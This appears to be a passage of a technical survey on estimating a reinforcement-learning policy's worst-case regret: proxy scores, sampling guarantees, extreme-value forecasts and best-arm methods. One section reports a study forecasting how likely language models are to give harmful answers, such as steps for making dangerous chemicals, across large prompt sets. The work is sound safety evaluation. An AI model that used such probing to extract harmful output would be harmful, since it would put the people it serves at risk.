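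Suppose that the environment is deterministic and that V is the tested policy's exact value function. In one episode, the policy visits the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Another policy could repeat the first k actions, which would yield the same rewards and lead to the same state sₖ, and then behave like the tested policy. It would earn

Wₖ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ).

The best policy earns at least this much for every k. Since the tested policy's value is V(s₀), it follows that

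R(M, π) ≥ maxₖ Wₖ − V(s₀).

The bound is never negative, because W₀ is V(s₀). Suppose the value is 0.4 at the start, and three lucky turns take the policy to a junction where the value is 0.8. With γ = 0.95 and no rewards so far, W₃ is 0.95³ × 0.8 = 0.69, so the regret is at least 0.29. This holds even if the policy then takes a wrong turn and the episode fails. MaxMC's score would reflect this regret only if some episode had reached the goal.

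The argument holds only if transitions are deterministic, meaning that the same actions always lead to the same states. Suppose an episode consists of one coin flip, with a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and the policy learns the result just before it receives the reward. The value is 0.5 at the start and 1 after heads, so the formula gives a regret of at least 0.5. The true regret is zero because the policy has no decisions to make.

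If the policy is deterministic too, the bound still holds but is zero however high the regret is. Every episode goes exactly as the value function predicts, so every Wₖ equals V(s₀). The bound can be positive only if the policy sometimes makes a lucky choice. This matters for finished policies, because evaluators often make them deterministic by having them always take the most probable action.

In practice, a learned estimate V̂ replaces the exact value V, and taking the maximum tends to select states where V̂ is too high. In a maze with a walled-off goal, V̂ might rise from 0.3 to 0.9 when the goal comes into view behind the wall. Without discounting, the estimated regret would be 0.6, although no policy can reach the goal.

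To limit such errors, Mead and colleagues look only n steps ahead from each state sₜ. They calculate the W values from sₜ instead of s₀ and subtract the last value in the window, rather than V̂(sₜ), from the highest:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = (highest W in the window) − (W at the end of the window).

This measures how far the policy's prospects have fallen from their peak. The method averages Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ over all window lengths, with weights proportional to λⁿ, and then over all the states in the episode. With learned values, the result is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound.

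In the five mazes above, λ = 1 puts all the weight on windows that reach the end of the episode. A failed episode scores 0.6 because its prospects fall from 0.6 to 0, and a successful episode scores 0 because it ends at its peak of 1. The average score is therefore 0.6 times the failure rate, or 0, 0.30, 0.54, 0.60 and 0.60 in the order of the table. This ranks the four solvable mazes correctly, but the unsolvable maze ties with the highest-regret maze.

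Mead and colleagues break the tie by also setting the score to zero if the policy has never solved the environment. The final scores are 0, 0.30, 0.54, 0 and 0. A search would now return the rarely solved maze, which has a regret of 0.9, and discard the solvable maze whose regret is 1.

For training, MNA did much better than the older scores in some tasks. Mead and colleagues compared them on ordinary mazes, on mazes with a locked door that the agent must open with a key, and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes to storage places. The table shows the percentage of test episodes that the trained policies solved, averaged over eight runs, with standard errors of at most 5 points.

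| Training method | Ordinary mazes | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random environments | 76 | 52 | 0 |
| SFL (learnability) | 88 | 68 | 2 |
| PLR with PVL | 75 | 3 | 13 |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83 | 29 | 36 |
| PLR with MNA | 92 | 84 | 36 |
| ACCEL with PVL | 87 | 45 | 16 |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86 | 72 | 51 |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91 | 90 | 21 |

Few random mazes require the key, because there is usually a way around the door. PLR with PVL or MaxMC evidently did not select the few that do, since its policies did worse than those trained on random mazes. Policies trained by PLR with MNA solved 84% of the test episodes.

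In Sokoban, ACCEL did much better with MaxMC than with MNA. Mead and colleagues suggest that most random puzzles are impossible and score zero under both measures, while many of the remaining ones are hard. If so, a score that favours the easier ones could produce a better curriculum. MNA might then have identified the hardest puzzles correctly and still produced a weaker policy, so we can't tell from training results alone which score ranks environments better.

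Mead and colleagues also trained a program to generate environments with the highest possible score. When the score was PVL or MaxMC, policies trained on these environments were no better than those trained on random environments, and usually worse. This result is a reason for caution about searching for the maximum of these scores.

### Changing only the regret estimator

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested an estimator more directly, by comparing it with the exact regret inside the same training method. In one task, a mouse looks for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze. A policy that ignores the cheese and goes to the corner earns almost the full return in training, but has high regret in the rare mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. A good regret estimate should pick out these mazes, which show that the policy learned the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied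 the share of such mazes among the randomly generated ones from 0.001% to 10%.

They ran PLR and ACCEL with two estimators, both of which subtract the policy's current average return from an estimate of the best achievable value. The first estimator, which resembles MaxMC, uses the highest return recorded in that maze so far. The second uses the exact optimum, which a graph algorithm calculates.

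Policies trained on random mazes learned to go to the cheese only when about 10% of the mazes exposed the wrong goal. PLR and ACCEL needed at most 1% with either estimator. In a second task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, random training also succeeded at 1%. ACCEL with the exact optimum learned the intended goal in all three of the study's tasks, even at 0.001%.

In the third task, the mouse collects keys and uses them to open chests. Most mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. The rare ones have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a policy that has learned to collect every key wastes time there. ACCEL with the recorded maximum did worse in these rare mazes than random training, although it succeeded with the exact optimum. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that chests are scarce in these mazes, so the policy rarely earns a high return by chance. The recorded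 maximum is then far below the true one, and the estimated regret is too low. This error hurt ACCEL more than PLR, apparently because ACCEL's edits let it produce more of the environments that the estimator wrongly ranks highly.

The study also measured how often each method selected the rare mazes, which tests the selection directly. Both methods selected them more often than random sampling did in all three tasks when they used the exact optimum. When they used the recorded maximum, they did so in the two cheese tasks but not in the task with keys and chests. This comparison covers only two groups of mazes, so it doesn't show whether the estimator ranked individual mazes correctly.

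### Scoring a finished policy

A curriculum can ignore an environment that the policy never solves, because there is no success to learn from yet and the environment may score well later, once the policy has improved elsewhere. A finished policy doesn't improve, so its learnability in such an environment stays at zero. The search therefore discards every environment that the policy never solves, including the solvable ones, which are among those with the greatest regret. MNA's rule for never-solved environments has the same effect.

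For tasks that end in either success or failure and have deterministic transitions, the failure rate is a better guide than any of these scores, because it equals the regret wherever the policy has succeeded at least once. The searcher needs a reference policy, or other evidence of whether an environment is solvable, only where the policy has never succeeded. If the tested policy solves 930 of 1,000 candidates at least once, the searcher has to train at most 70 reference policies.

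Tasks with graded returns are harder. Suppose a walking robot could earn 300 on some terrain, but the tested policy earns 100 in every episode, so its regret is 200. An accurate value function predicts 100 at the start, the highest recorded return is also 100, and no step goes better or worse than predicted. PVL and MNA are then zero, as is the gap that MaxMC measures at the start of the episode. These scores depend on differences between a policy's episodes, or between predicted and actual returns, so they can't reveal a mistake that the policy makes every time and the value function already accounts for. TRACED's prediction error doesn't depend on such differences, but it measures how unfamiliar the terrain is to the model, not how much a better policy would earn.

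Before relying on a proxy score, a searcher can check it on a few dozen candidate environments by training reference policies for them and comparing the resulting regret estimates with the scores. The comparison should focus on the environments with the highest estimated regret, because a score can correlate well with regret overall and still be low for the worst environment.

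## Sampling a subset of environments

If every score requires its own training run, a searcher may be able to score only some of the candidate environments. Choosing them at random lets the searcher use elementary probability to calculate how likely the sample is to include a bad environment, even without knowing anything about how the simulators work. The calculations below assume that the searcher measures the regret of each sampled environment without error. They also apply to a search for the lowest value.

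### Subsets of a finite list

A random subset of n out of K environments contains the worst one with probability n/K, which is 25% for 5 out of 20. Often a searcher would be satisfied with finding one of the worst few. The probability that the subset contains at least one of the m worst is

1 − C(K − m, n) / C(K, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the probability that all n come from the other K − m environments. For 5 out of 20 and m = 3, it is 6,188/15,504, or 40%, so the subset includes at least one of the worst three with probability 60%. The worst environment in a random subset has an average rank of (K + 1)/(n + 1) in the full list, which is 3.5 here.

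*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* allows a new subset of environments in each round. If each of four rounds draws 5 of 20 environments at random, a given environment appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.75⁴ ≈ 68%. Redrawing makes sense in that paper's setting because the reward estimate changes between rounds, and the worst environment may change with it. For a fixed policy, redrawing wastes effort because the four subsets contain only about 14 different environments on average, whereas four subsets without repeats would cover all 20.

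The searcher has to score nearly the whole list to have a high probability of including the single worst environment. In a long list, finding one of the worst 5% requires scoring far fewer environments, as these sample sizes for 95% probability show.

| Environments in the list | Worst 5% | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 19 |
| 100 | 5 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 57 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 59 |

### The quantile guarantee

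The sample size stops growing at 59, so the same approach works for infinite sets, such as all the robots whose mass and friction lie in given ranges. The searcher draws N environments independently from some probability distribution. Each draw misses the worst fraction e of environments with probability 1 − e, so all N miss it with probability (1 − e)ᴺ. If at least one draw hits it, at most a fraction e of environments are worse than the worst one seen. For this to happen with confidence 1 − d, (1 − e)ᴺ must be at most d, which gives

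N ≥ ln(1/d) / ln(1/(1 − e)).

At 95% confidence, N is 59 for e = 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. A smaller e requires many more samples because N is roughly proportional to 1/e. Raising the confidence adds relatively few. For e = 1%, going from 95% to 99.9% increases N from 299 to 688.

The formula comes from robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers for machines with uncertain physical properties. Chen and Zhou (2008), in *Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control*, credit it to Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis*, and to Khargonekar and Tikku, who derived it independently. Engineers turned to sampling because computing the exact worst case is often NP-hard, as it is for general uncertainty sets of transition functions. *Randomized and robust methods for uncertain systems using R-RoMulOC* (2016) gives an example for a satellite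 controller in which e is 10% and d is one in a million, so the formula requires only 132 samples.

Estimating how common failures are takes many more samples. The standard Chernoff bound requires about 18,400 samples to estimate, within one percentage point and at 95% confidence, the fraction of environments in which a policy fails.

Chen and Zhou show that no smaller sample is enough if regret varies continuously across the set. Ties for the highest regret can reduce the number of samples needed. If 10% of environments share the highest regret, 29 samples include at least one of them with 95% probability.

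In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) applied this kind of guarantee to policies in environments with unknown transition probabilities. Their benchmarks included a drone flying between obstacles in varying weather. For most benchmarks, they scored each policy in 300 random environments and concluded, with 99% confidence, that it would do worse than their stated minimum in at most 2.7% of environments. The formula would give 1.5% if the scores were exact, but the higher figure also allows for errors in estimating each score from simulated episodes.

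The fractions measured in these benchmarks were 0.2% to 0.5%. This is about as expected, because the fraction of environments worse than the worst of N samples averages 1/(N + 1), or 0.33% for N = 300. The guaranteed fraction is higher because it has to cover unlucky samples.

Researchers may want to discard the worst few sampled environments, for instance because their simulators are faulty, but this weakens the guarantee. When Schnitzer and colleagues discarded the worst 5 of 300, the bound rose from 2.7% to 5.2%, and discarding 10 raised it to 7.5%.

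Chen and Zhou's example of discarding samples contains an error. They report that setting aside the worst 100 of 8,000 samples lowers the confidence for e = 0.1% only from 99.966% to 99.951%. Their formula actually gives a confidence of practically zero. Only about 8 of the samples fall in the worst 0.1%, so the 101st-worst is almost certainly outside it. For 99.95% confidence, e would have to be about 1.7%.

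### Testing a policy on the environments that shaped it

The formula holds only if the policy doesn't depend on the sample. If developers use the sampled environments to improve the policy, it may do well in those and still fail in many others. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore used separate environments for training and for checking.

The scenario approach, a more general theory that also comes from control engineering, covers solutions chosen to fit the sample. *Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2025) gives a version for convex problems with m adjustable numbers:

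N ≥ (2/e) · (ln(1/d) + m).

For e = 5% and 95% confidence, the formula gives 520 samples for ten adjustable numbers. A fixed policy has m = 1, because only the worst score is fitted to the sample. The formula then gives 160 samples instead of 59, since it isn't tight in this case. The formula doesn't apply to training a neural network, which isn't a convex problem, so the practical solution is to draw a fresh sample after each change to the policy. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats the policy as fixed when it derives a guarantee for unseen tasks.

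### Rare environments and the choice of distribution

The guarantee limits how common worse environments are but not how bad they are. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives an example in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. Most layouts have no traps, but about 0.15% have many. A sample of 96 layouts has a 13% chance of including one with many traps. Otherwise, the searcher can correctly conclude, with 95% confidence, that at most 3.1% of layouts are worse than the worst one seen, but can't tell from this that the agent's regret is far higher in some of them. The searcher would need 1,996 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one layout with many traps.

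In "at most 1% of environments", the 1% is measured under the distribution that the searcher samples from. In the cheese task of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, two generators could produce the same set of mazes but differ in how often they produce one that exposes the wrong goal. A 95% chance of finding such a maze takes 29 samples if the generator produces them 10% of the time, but about 300,000 if it produces them 0.001% of the time.

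In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu argue for sampling from the uniform distribution when nobody knows the true one. But what counts as uniform depends on how the searcher measures the parameters. Suppose a robot falls whenever friction is below 0.05, and friction can be anywhere from 0.01 to 1. If the searcher samples friction uniformly, each sample has a 4% chance of making the robot fall, and 59 samples all miss the failure with probability 9%. Sampling the logarithm of friction uniformly raises the chance per sample to 35%, so 59 samples are practically certain to include a fall.

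A search can sample more from conditions that are likely to be difficult, because its distribution doesn't have to match how often each environment occurs in reality. The guarantee then applies to the altered distribution, so it no longer shows how often the policy would encounter such environments after deployment.

### Bounding severity by covering the parameter space

To bound the regret in unsampled environments, the searcher has to assume that similar environments have similar regret. *Probabilistic guarantees on the objective value for the scenario approach* (2022) points out that, in optimisation generally, guarantees on how often a solution fails don't bound the worst-case objective without further assumptions, such as Lipschitz continuity, which limits how steeply a function can change.

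Suppose each environment has k parameters, such as mass, friction and wind strength, all scaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose also that, for some constant L, the regrets of two environments differ by at most Lx when no parameter differs by more than x. The searcher scores a grid of environments, using the values 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 for each parameter. Every environment is within 0.05 of some grid point in every parameter, so the highest regret in the whole set exceeds the highest on the grid by at most 0.05L, or 0.1 if L = 2.

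The grid has 10ᵏ points, or a million for six parameters. At one minute per reference policy, scoring every point would take almost two years. Halving the step would halve the possible error but multiply the number of points by 64.

Random sampling doesn't avoid this growth. The environments within x of the worst one in every parameter make up at least xᵏ of the space, even if the worst one is in a corner. Their regret is within Lx of the maximum. If xᵏ is 1%, a random sample of 299 environments includes at least one of them with at least 95% probability. The table shows how far below the maximum the highest regret in such a sample may be, for L = 2.

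| Parameters | Points in a grid of step 0.1 | Possible shortfall with 299 random samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.93 |

If regret can't exceed 1, knowing that the shortfall could be as large as 0.93 is almost useless. To reduce it to 0.1 with six parameters, the searcher would need about 3 million random samples if the worst environment is well inside the space, and about 190 million if it is in a corner. The quantile guarantee doesn't depend on the number of parameters. Schnitzer and colleagues tested drone environments with 15 parameters and a betting game with one, and 300 samples gave a bound of 2.7% for both.

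The searcher also has to know L. If the transition probabilities are available, the searcher can bound L from how much they change between environments. For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, moving at most 0.001 of the probability at each state and action changes any policy's value by at most 0.09, where values range from 0 to 10. Regret therefore changes by at most 0.18. With only simulators, the searcher has to get L from physical knowledge or estimate it from the sampled scores, and the estimate is too low if the sample misses the place where regret rises most steeply. Some sets have no useful L. For example, moving one wall in a maze can cut off the route that the policy always takes, which may raise its regret from 0 to almost 1.

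### Extrapolating from the highest scores

Extreme-value theory can estimate severity from far fewer samples, given an assumption about how quickly high scores become rare. As the number of independent draws grows, the distribution of the highest draw, suitably rescaled, can approach only three families, each corresponding to a kind of tail. With each tenfold increase in rarity, scores may move closer to a fixed maximum, rise by a constant amount (an exponential tail), or rise by ever larger amounts (a heavy tail).

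Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 environments, about one in 100 has a regret above 0.30, and the highest regrets suggest that one in 1,000 is above 0.38. Each kind of tail can fit both figures but gives a different forecast. The bounded and heavy tails below are generalised Pareto distributions with shape parameters of −0.2 and 0.2 respectively. These distributions are the standard model for scores above a high threshold.

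| Tail | Regret exceeded by 1 in 10,000 | Regret exceeded by 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Exponential | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Heavy | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Regret has a maximum if returns do, so a heavy tail can't continue forever, but it may describe the range that matters. A sample of 1,000 usually contains too few extreme scores to tell these tails apart, and analysts often assume one. *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing* (2025) assumed an exponential tail, by fixing the shape parameter at zero, in a contest to estimate how often three extreme rainfall events occur in 50 runs of a climate model, using only 4 of the runs. Two of the events never occurred in those 4.

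Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tested the exponential assumption on a large scale. They wanted to predict the worst response of a language model to many thousands of prompts after testing it on a few hundred. For each prompt, they computed the probability p that the model would give a particular harmful answer, such as a step in making a dangerous chemical. This probability is above zero even if the model normally refuses. Their score is −log(−log p), which has no upper limit, unlike p itself. The forecast then takes four steps:

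1. Sort the scores of the m tested prompts and keep the ten highest.
2. Estimate that a fraction i/(m + 1) of all prompts score above the i-th highest.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these fractions, as a function of the score.
4. Extend the line to the score that one prompt in n exceeds, which is the forecast for the highest score among n prompts.

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across four language models, their straight-line forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, was wrong by 2.4 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 250. The straight-line forecasts were within a factor of ten in 72% of cases. They were too low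 in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. For forecasts about 10,000 prompts, testing 1,000 prompts instead of 100 reduced the average error from 2.2 to 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Schwarzer and Niekum explain that these forecasts are more often too high than too low because the highest score in a sample is, on average, rarer than step 2 assumes, which makes the fitted line rise too fast. They also identify two errors that depend on the model or policy under test. If the tail isn't exponential, the true scores curve away from the line. If a rare kind of input is missing from the sample, the line describes only the common kinds. No forecasting method can correct for this if scores on common inputs carry no information about the missing kind.

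Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven language models on real user prompts marked as toxic, and the forecast was too low for all of them. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were less often too low. This may be because they generated all their prompts for a substance from the same instruction, which probably made the prompts more alike than those of real users.

Schwarzer and Niekum also applied the method to regret, in the grid with rare traps. They computed regret exactly and used 96 layouts to forecast the highest regret among 1,920 others. They designed this task to make the forecast fail, since the 96 layouts usually contain no trap layout, while the 1,920 contain about three. Correcting the forecast with errors measured on other sets of layouts reduced the squared error by a factor of 6. Retraining the agent to make its regret easier to forecast, combined with such a correction, reduced it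 by a factor of 52. Retraining doesn't help someone who must test a policy as it is, and the correction requires scoring thousands of layouts beforehand.

Checking a forecast for one environment in 100,000 requires scoring on the order of 100,000 environments, which the method is meant to avoid. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) calls such evaluation extremely difficult in practice. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts at most three orders of magnitude beyond the sample and assumed that the tested prompts came from the same distribution as the later ones.

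Extrapolation also doesn't identify the environment that has the estimated regret, but it can help the searcher decide where to look. Jones and colleagues used forecasts to choose between two programs for generating prompts, one of which could generate more prompts than the other within a fixed budget. They chose the program that would find the higher probability in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the program that was more often better. When the two results differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were right in 79% of cases. A searcher could compare two generators of environments in the same way.

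If the searcher knows which kinds of environment exist, sampling each kind separately is safer than extrapolating from one kind to another. In the grid task, sampling 59 layouts with traps and 59 without would be enough for the 5% guarantee to hold in both groups at once with 90% confidence. Trap layouts would make up half the sample, although they are only 0.15% of the set.

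## Rollout noise, selection and computing cost

The guarantees for random subsets assume that the searcher measures regret without error. In practice, each score is an average over a limited number of rollouts, so a search for the worst score tends to pick environments where the tested policy was unlucky. More rollouts reduce this error but take more computing time. Training the reference policies also takes computing time.

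### Why the worst observed score exaggerates

Suppose a policy succeeds 90% of the time in each of 100 environments, and the searcher runs it ten times in each. The chance of six or fewer successes in any one environment is 1.28%. The chance that at least one of the 100 environments has an observed success rate of 60% or less is 1 − 0.9872¹⁰⁰, or about 72%. On average, the lowest observed rate is 61%. The search therefore appears to find a serious weakness in a policy that does equally well everywhere. With 100 episodes per environment, the lowest observed rate still averages about 82%.

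The highest estimate of regret can be too high because it tends to come from an environment where the tested policy was unlucky and the reference policy was lucky.

Noise can also make the search return the wrong environment. Suppose the policy succeeds 70% of the time in one environment and 90% of the time in each of 99 others. If the search runs ten episodes in each environment and breaks ties at random, the one with the lowest observed success rate is actually the worst only about 26% of the time.

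To remove the exaggeration, the searcher can run fresh episodes in the selected environment and report only their average. When the true rate is 90% everywhere, this average is 90% in expectation, whichever environment the search selected. The fresh episodes have to come after the last selection. Re-running the ten lowest environments for 100 episodes each and reporting the lowest new average would give about 85%, because picking the lowest of the ten is another selection.

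Fresh rollouts can't recover an environment that the searcher has already dropped. In the example with one hard environment, that environment is among the ten lowest-scoring after the first round only about 65% of the time.

### Re-running the worst percentiles

To test a trained policy, Rutherford and colleagues sample 10,000 random environments, keeping only those in which the goal can be reached, and run the policy for ten episodes in each. They then take the α% with the lowest success rates, run the policy in those again, and report the average success rate of the new episodes.

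This average estimates the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the outcomes in the worst α% of cases. For α = 1%, it is the average success rate in the worst 100 of the 10,000 environments. For α = 100%, it is the ordinary average. In the robot-navigation task, the compared training methods had similar averages at α = 100% but differed clearly in the worst few percent.

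CVaR is easier to estimate than the success rate in the single worst environment because it averages over many environments. Ten episodes in one environment give an estimate of its success rate with a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. With ten new episodes in each of 100 environments, the standard error of their average success rate is at most 1.6 points. But the average doesn't identify the worst environment, and it can hide one that is much worse than the other 99.

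The re-run average is unbiased for the selected environments, but these are not exactly the worst α%. Suppose the policy succeeds 50% of the time in 100 hard environments and 95% of the time in the other 9,900. After ten episodes in each, the 100 with the lowest success rates consist of about 84 hard environments and 16 others that scored low by chance. For α = 1%, the expected results are as follows.

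| Quantity | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| First-round episodes in the selected environments | 48% |
| Fresh episodes in the selected environments | 57% |
| True CVaR | 50% |

The true average of the worst 100 environments always lies between the two expected averages. The first-round average is too low because the environments were selected partly for bad luck in those same episodes, and the fresh average is too high because no set of 100 environments has a lower true average than the worst 100. Reporting both would show how much the selection matters, and more first-round episodes would bring them closer together.

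### How many rollouts uniform accuracy takes

A searcher can avoid serious selection errors by making every estimate accurate at once. Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of episodes without any assumption about how returns are distributed, except that they lie between 0 and 1. For n independent episodes in one environment, it limits the probability of an error of ε or more:

P(|average return − value| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

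With K environments, the probability that at least one estimate is off by ε or more is at most K times as large. Setting 2K exp(−2nε²) equal to d, the accepted probability of failure, and solving for n gives

n = ln(2K/d) / (2ε²).

Estimating the policy's value in all 100 environments to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, takes ln(4,000)/0.005, or about 1,660, episodes per environment and 166,000 in total. The environment with the lowest average then has a true value within 0.1 of the lowest true value, because its estimate may be 0.05 too low and the worst environment's estimate may be 0.05 too high.

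Increasing the number of environments from 100 to 10,000 raises n only from 1,660 to 2,580. Accuracy has a much larger effect, because halving ε quadruples n.

Estimating regret with the same accuracy takes about 6,640 episodes of each policy per environment. If the searcher pairs each episode of the reference policy with one of the tested policy, the difference between their returns ranges from −1 to 1. This range is twice as wide as that of a single return, so estimating regret takes four times as many episodes of each policy.

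Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance. If the searcher knew that success rates were near 90%, a normal approximation would give about 440 episodes per environment instead of 1,660.

### Dropping environments along the way

Running the same number of episodes in every environment wastes many of them on environments that are clearly not the worst. Suppose the searcher in the earlier example, with one environment at 70% and 99 at 90%, can run 1,000 episodes. Running ten in each environment finds the worst one 26% of the time. Running five in each, keeping the 20 lowest and judging those on 25 new episodes each also takes 1,000 episodes, but finds it about 46% of the time.

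Statisticians call this problem best-arm identification, after the arms of slot machines with unknown payouts. Here each environment is an arm, and the "best" arm is the one with the highest regret. In the fixed-budget version, the number of episodes is given and the aim is to minimize the chance of a wrong choice. In the fixed-confidence version, the aim is to reach a given confidence in the choice with as few episodes as possible.

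**Successive halving** is a fixed-budget method that divides the budget equally among rounds. Each round runs the policy equally often in every remaining environment, then drops the half where the policy appears to perform best. The schedule for 64 environments and 38,400 episodes is as follows.

| Round | Environments left | Episodes in each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 100 |
| 2 | 32 | 200 |
| 3 | 16 | 400 |
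| 4 | 8 | 800 |
| 5 | 4 | 1,600 |
| 6 | 2 | 3,200 |

Each of the last two environments receives 6,300 episodes in total, whereas an equal division would give every environment 600.

Such methods need more episodes when other environments have regret close to that of the worst one. Goldberger (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification*, describes the usual measure of difficulty, H, as the largest value of j/Δⱼ², where Δⱼ is the gap in regret between the worst environment and the j-th worst. For Successive Rejects, an older method that drops one environment at a time, the error probability falls exponentially in T/(H log K), where T is the budget. The bound for successive halving is similar, apart from logarithmic factors.

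If 99 environments have a regret 0.1 below the worst, H is 100/0.1² = 10,000. If only one is that close and the other 98 are 0.4 below, H is 100/0.4² = 625, and these methods need roughly one sixteenth as many episodes for the same guarantee. The Hoeffding count is the same in both cases.

**Median elimination** is a fixed-confidence method. It also drops half of the environments in each round, but it sets the number of episodes so that the final choice is within ε of the worst with probability at least 1 − d. The allowed loss of accuracy is ε/4 in the first round and shrinks by a quarter in each later round, so the allowances add up to at most ε. The total number of episodes is proportional to (K/ε²) · ln(1/d), without the ln K that appears in the Hoeffding count.

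In practice, a search like this one doesn't get that saving. A standard version runs (4/εᵢ²) · ln(3/dᵢ) episodes in each remaining environment in round i, where εᵢ is the round's allowance and dᵢ is its permitted failure probability. The failure probability starts at d/2 and halves each round. For 100 environments, ε = 0.1 and d = 0.05, this is about 30,600 episodes per environment in the first round and over 20 million in total, whereas equal allocation gives the same guarantee with a total of 166,000.

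### A limit on fixed-budget methods

No single ideal can serve as the benchmark for all fixed-budget methods. Goldberger compares them with a "static oracle", which is given every environment's true score in advance and uses the scores to set each environment's share of the episodes. The oracle's probability of choosing the wrong environment falls exponentially as the budget grows. The question was whether a method without the true scores could match the oracle's exponential rate for every set of scores.

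Goldberger proves that with three or more environments, no method can match the oracle's rate for every set of scores. The proof covers a broad class of score distributions, including those for success-or-failure scores and normal distributions with known variance. For every method, there is some set of scores for which its rate is at most 1/(1 + ln(K)/8) times the oracle's, where K is the number of environments. The paper also gives a tighter bound, written as a sum, which is used to calculate the limits below.

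| Environments | Highest share of the oracle's rate that any method can guarantee |
|---|---|
| 3 | 85% |
| 20 | 45% |
| 100 | 29% |

At 29% of the rate, a method needs about 3.5 times as many episodes as the oracle to make errors equally rare.

The proof uses sets of scores that each differ from a common starting case in only one or two environments. To tell a set apart from the starting case, the method must often run the environments in which the two differ. Episodes used to prepare for one set are unavailable for the others, whereas the oracle is given the true set and can allocate its episodes for that set alone.

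The result doesn't favour equal allocation over elimination. Goldberger reports that Imbens and colleagues constructed an elimination method that dominates equal allocation when there are three or more arms and the scores are normally distributed with equal variance. The fixed-confidence version has no such limit, because a method called Track-and-Stop reaches the lowest possible number of episodes for every set of scores as the required confidence approaches certainty.

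### Scores that change during training

All these guarantees assume that each environment's scores are independent draws from a fixed distribution. This holds for a finished policy, whose value in an environment doesn't change, but not for regret estimated against a reference policy that is still training, because the reference policy's returns usually rise as it trains.

In the earlier example with environments X and Y, weak training lowered the estimate for X from 0.5 to 0.1, below the 0.2 for Y. Successive halving at that stage would drop X. Running more episodes first would not correct the order, because the error comes from the optimisation shortfall, not noise. A confidence interval around the current return covers the value of the half-trained policy, not the best achievable value.

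One way to restore the assumption is to learn the last decision of an episode first. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) does this for two-player games that the players can access only through a simulator. Its algorithm works backward from the last step and runs a best-arm routine at each state to choose a near-optimal action. When it compares actions at an earlier step, the later decisions are already fixed, so the distribution of each action's outcomes doesn't change.

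The method treats every combination of state and step separately, so it suits problems with few states. It also needs a bound on roughly how long it takes to reach the target. Asadi and colleagues note that without some extra knowledge of this kind, no algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy for such goals within a number of simulator calls that depends only on the number of states and actions and the required accuracy and confidence. This holds even with a single player. A searcher who knows nothing else about the environment therefore can't choose in advance a training length that is sure to be enough.

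### Collecting low-variance data when transitions change

A searcher can try to make each episode more informative, rather than run more episodes, by using importance sampling, which collects data with a policy other than the one being tested. The estimate multiplies each return by the probability that the tested policy would have chosen the same actions, divided by the probability that the data-collecting policy chose them. This ratio uses only action probabilities, so the method works even when the simulator's transition probabilities are unknown.

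Suppose a reward of 1 is behind the right of two doors, and the tested policy opens that door 1% of the time, so its value is 0.01. A data-collecting policy that opens each door half the time finds the reward in half of its episodes, and each success counts as 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The variance per episode falls from 0.0099 to 0.0001.

If the reward is behind the left door instead, the same data-collecting policy raises the variance from 0.0099 to 0.98, because each success now counts as 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. This is an increase by a factor of 99, the same factor by which the policy was designed to reduce variance in the other environment.

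Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Data-Collection Policy Learning for Low-Variance Online Policy Evaluation*, try to prevent this by designing for the transition function with the highest variance. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the data-collecting policy fixed and adjust the transition function to increase the variance of the estimate.
2. Hold that transition function fixed and adjust the policy to reduce the variance.

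An optional penalty keeps the transition function close to the original simulator.

The new method was tested on an inventory problem and on randomly generated environments with 30 states and 15 actions. In one test, each method was run with the transition function that was worst for it. The new method's variance rose least. The variance of two earlier variance-reducing methods rose more than that of plain Monte Carlo estimation, which runs the policy being tested. In the other test, all methods were run with the same altered transitions, chosen to maximise plain Monte Carlo's variance. The new method had the lowest variance, but the choice of transitions makes the comparison somewhat unfair to plain Monte Carlo.

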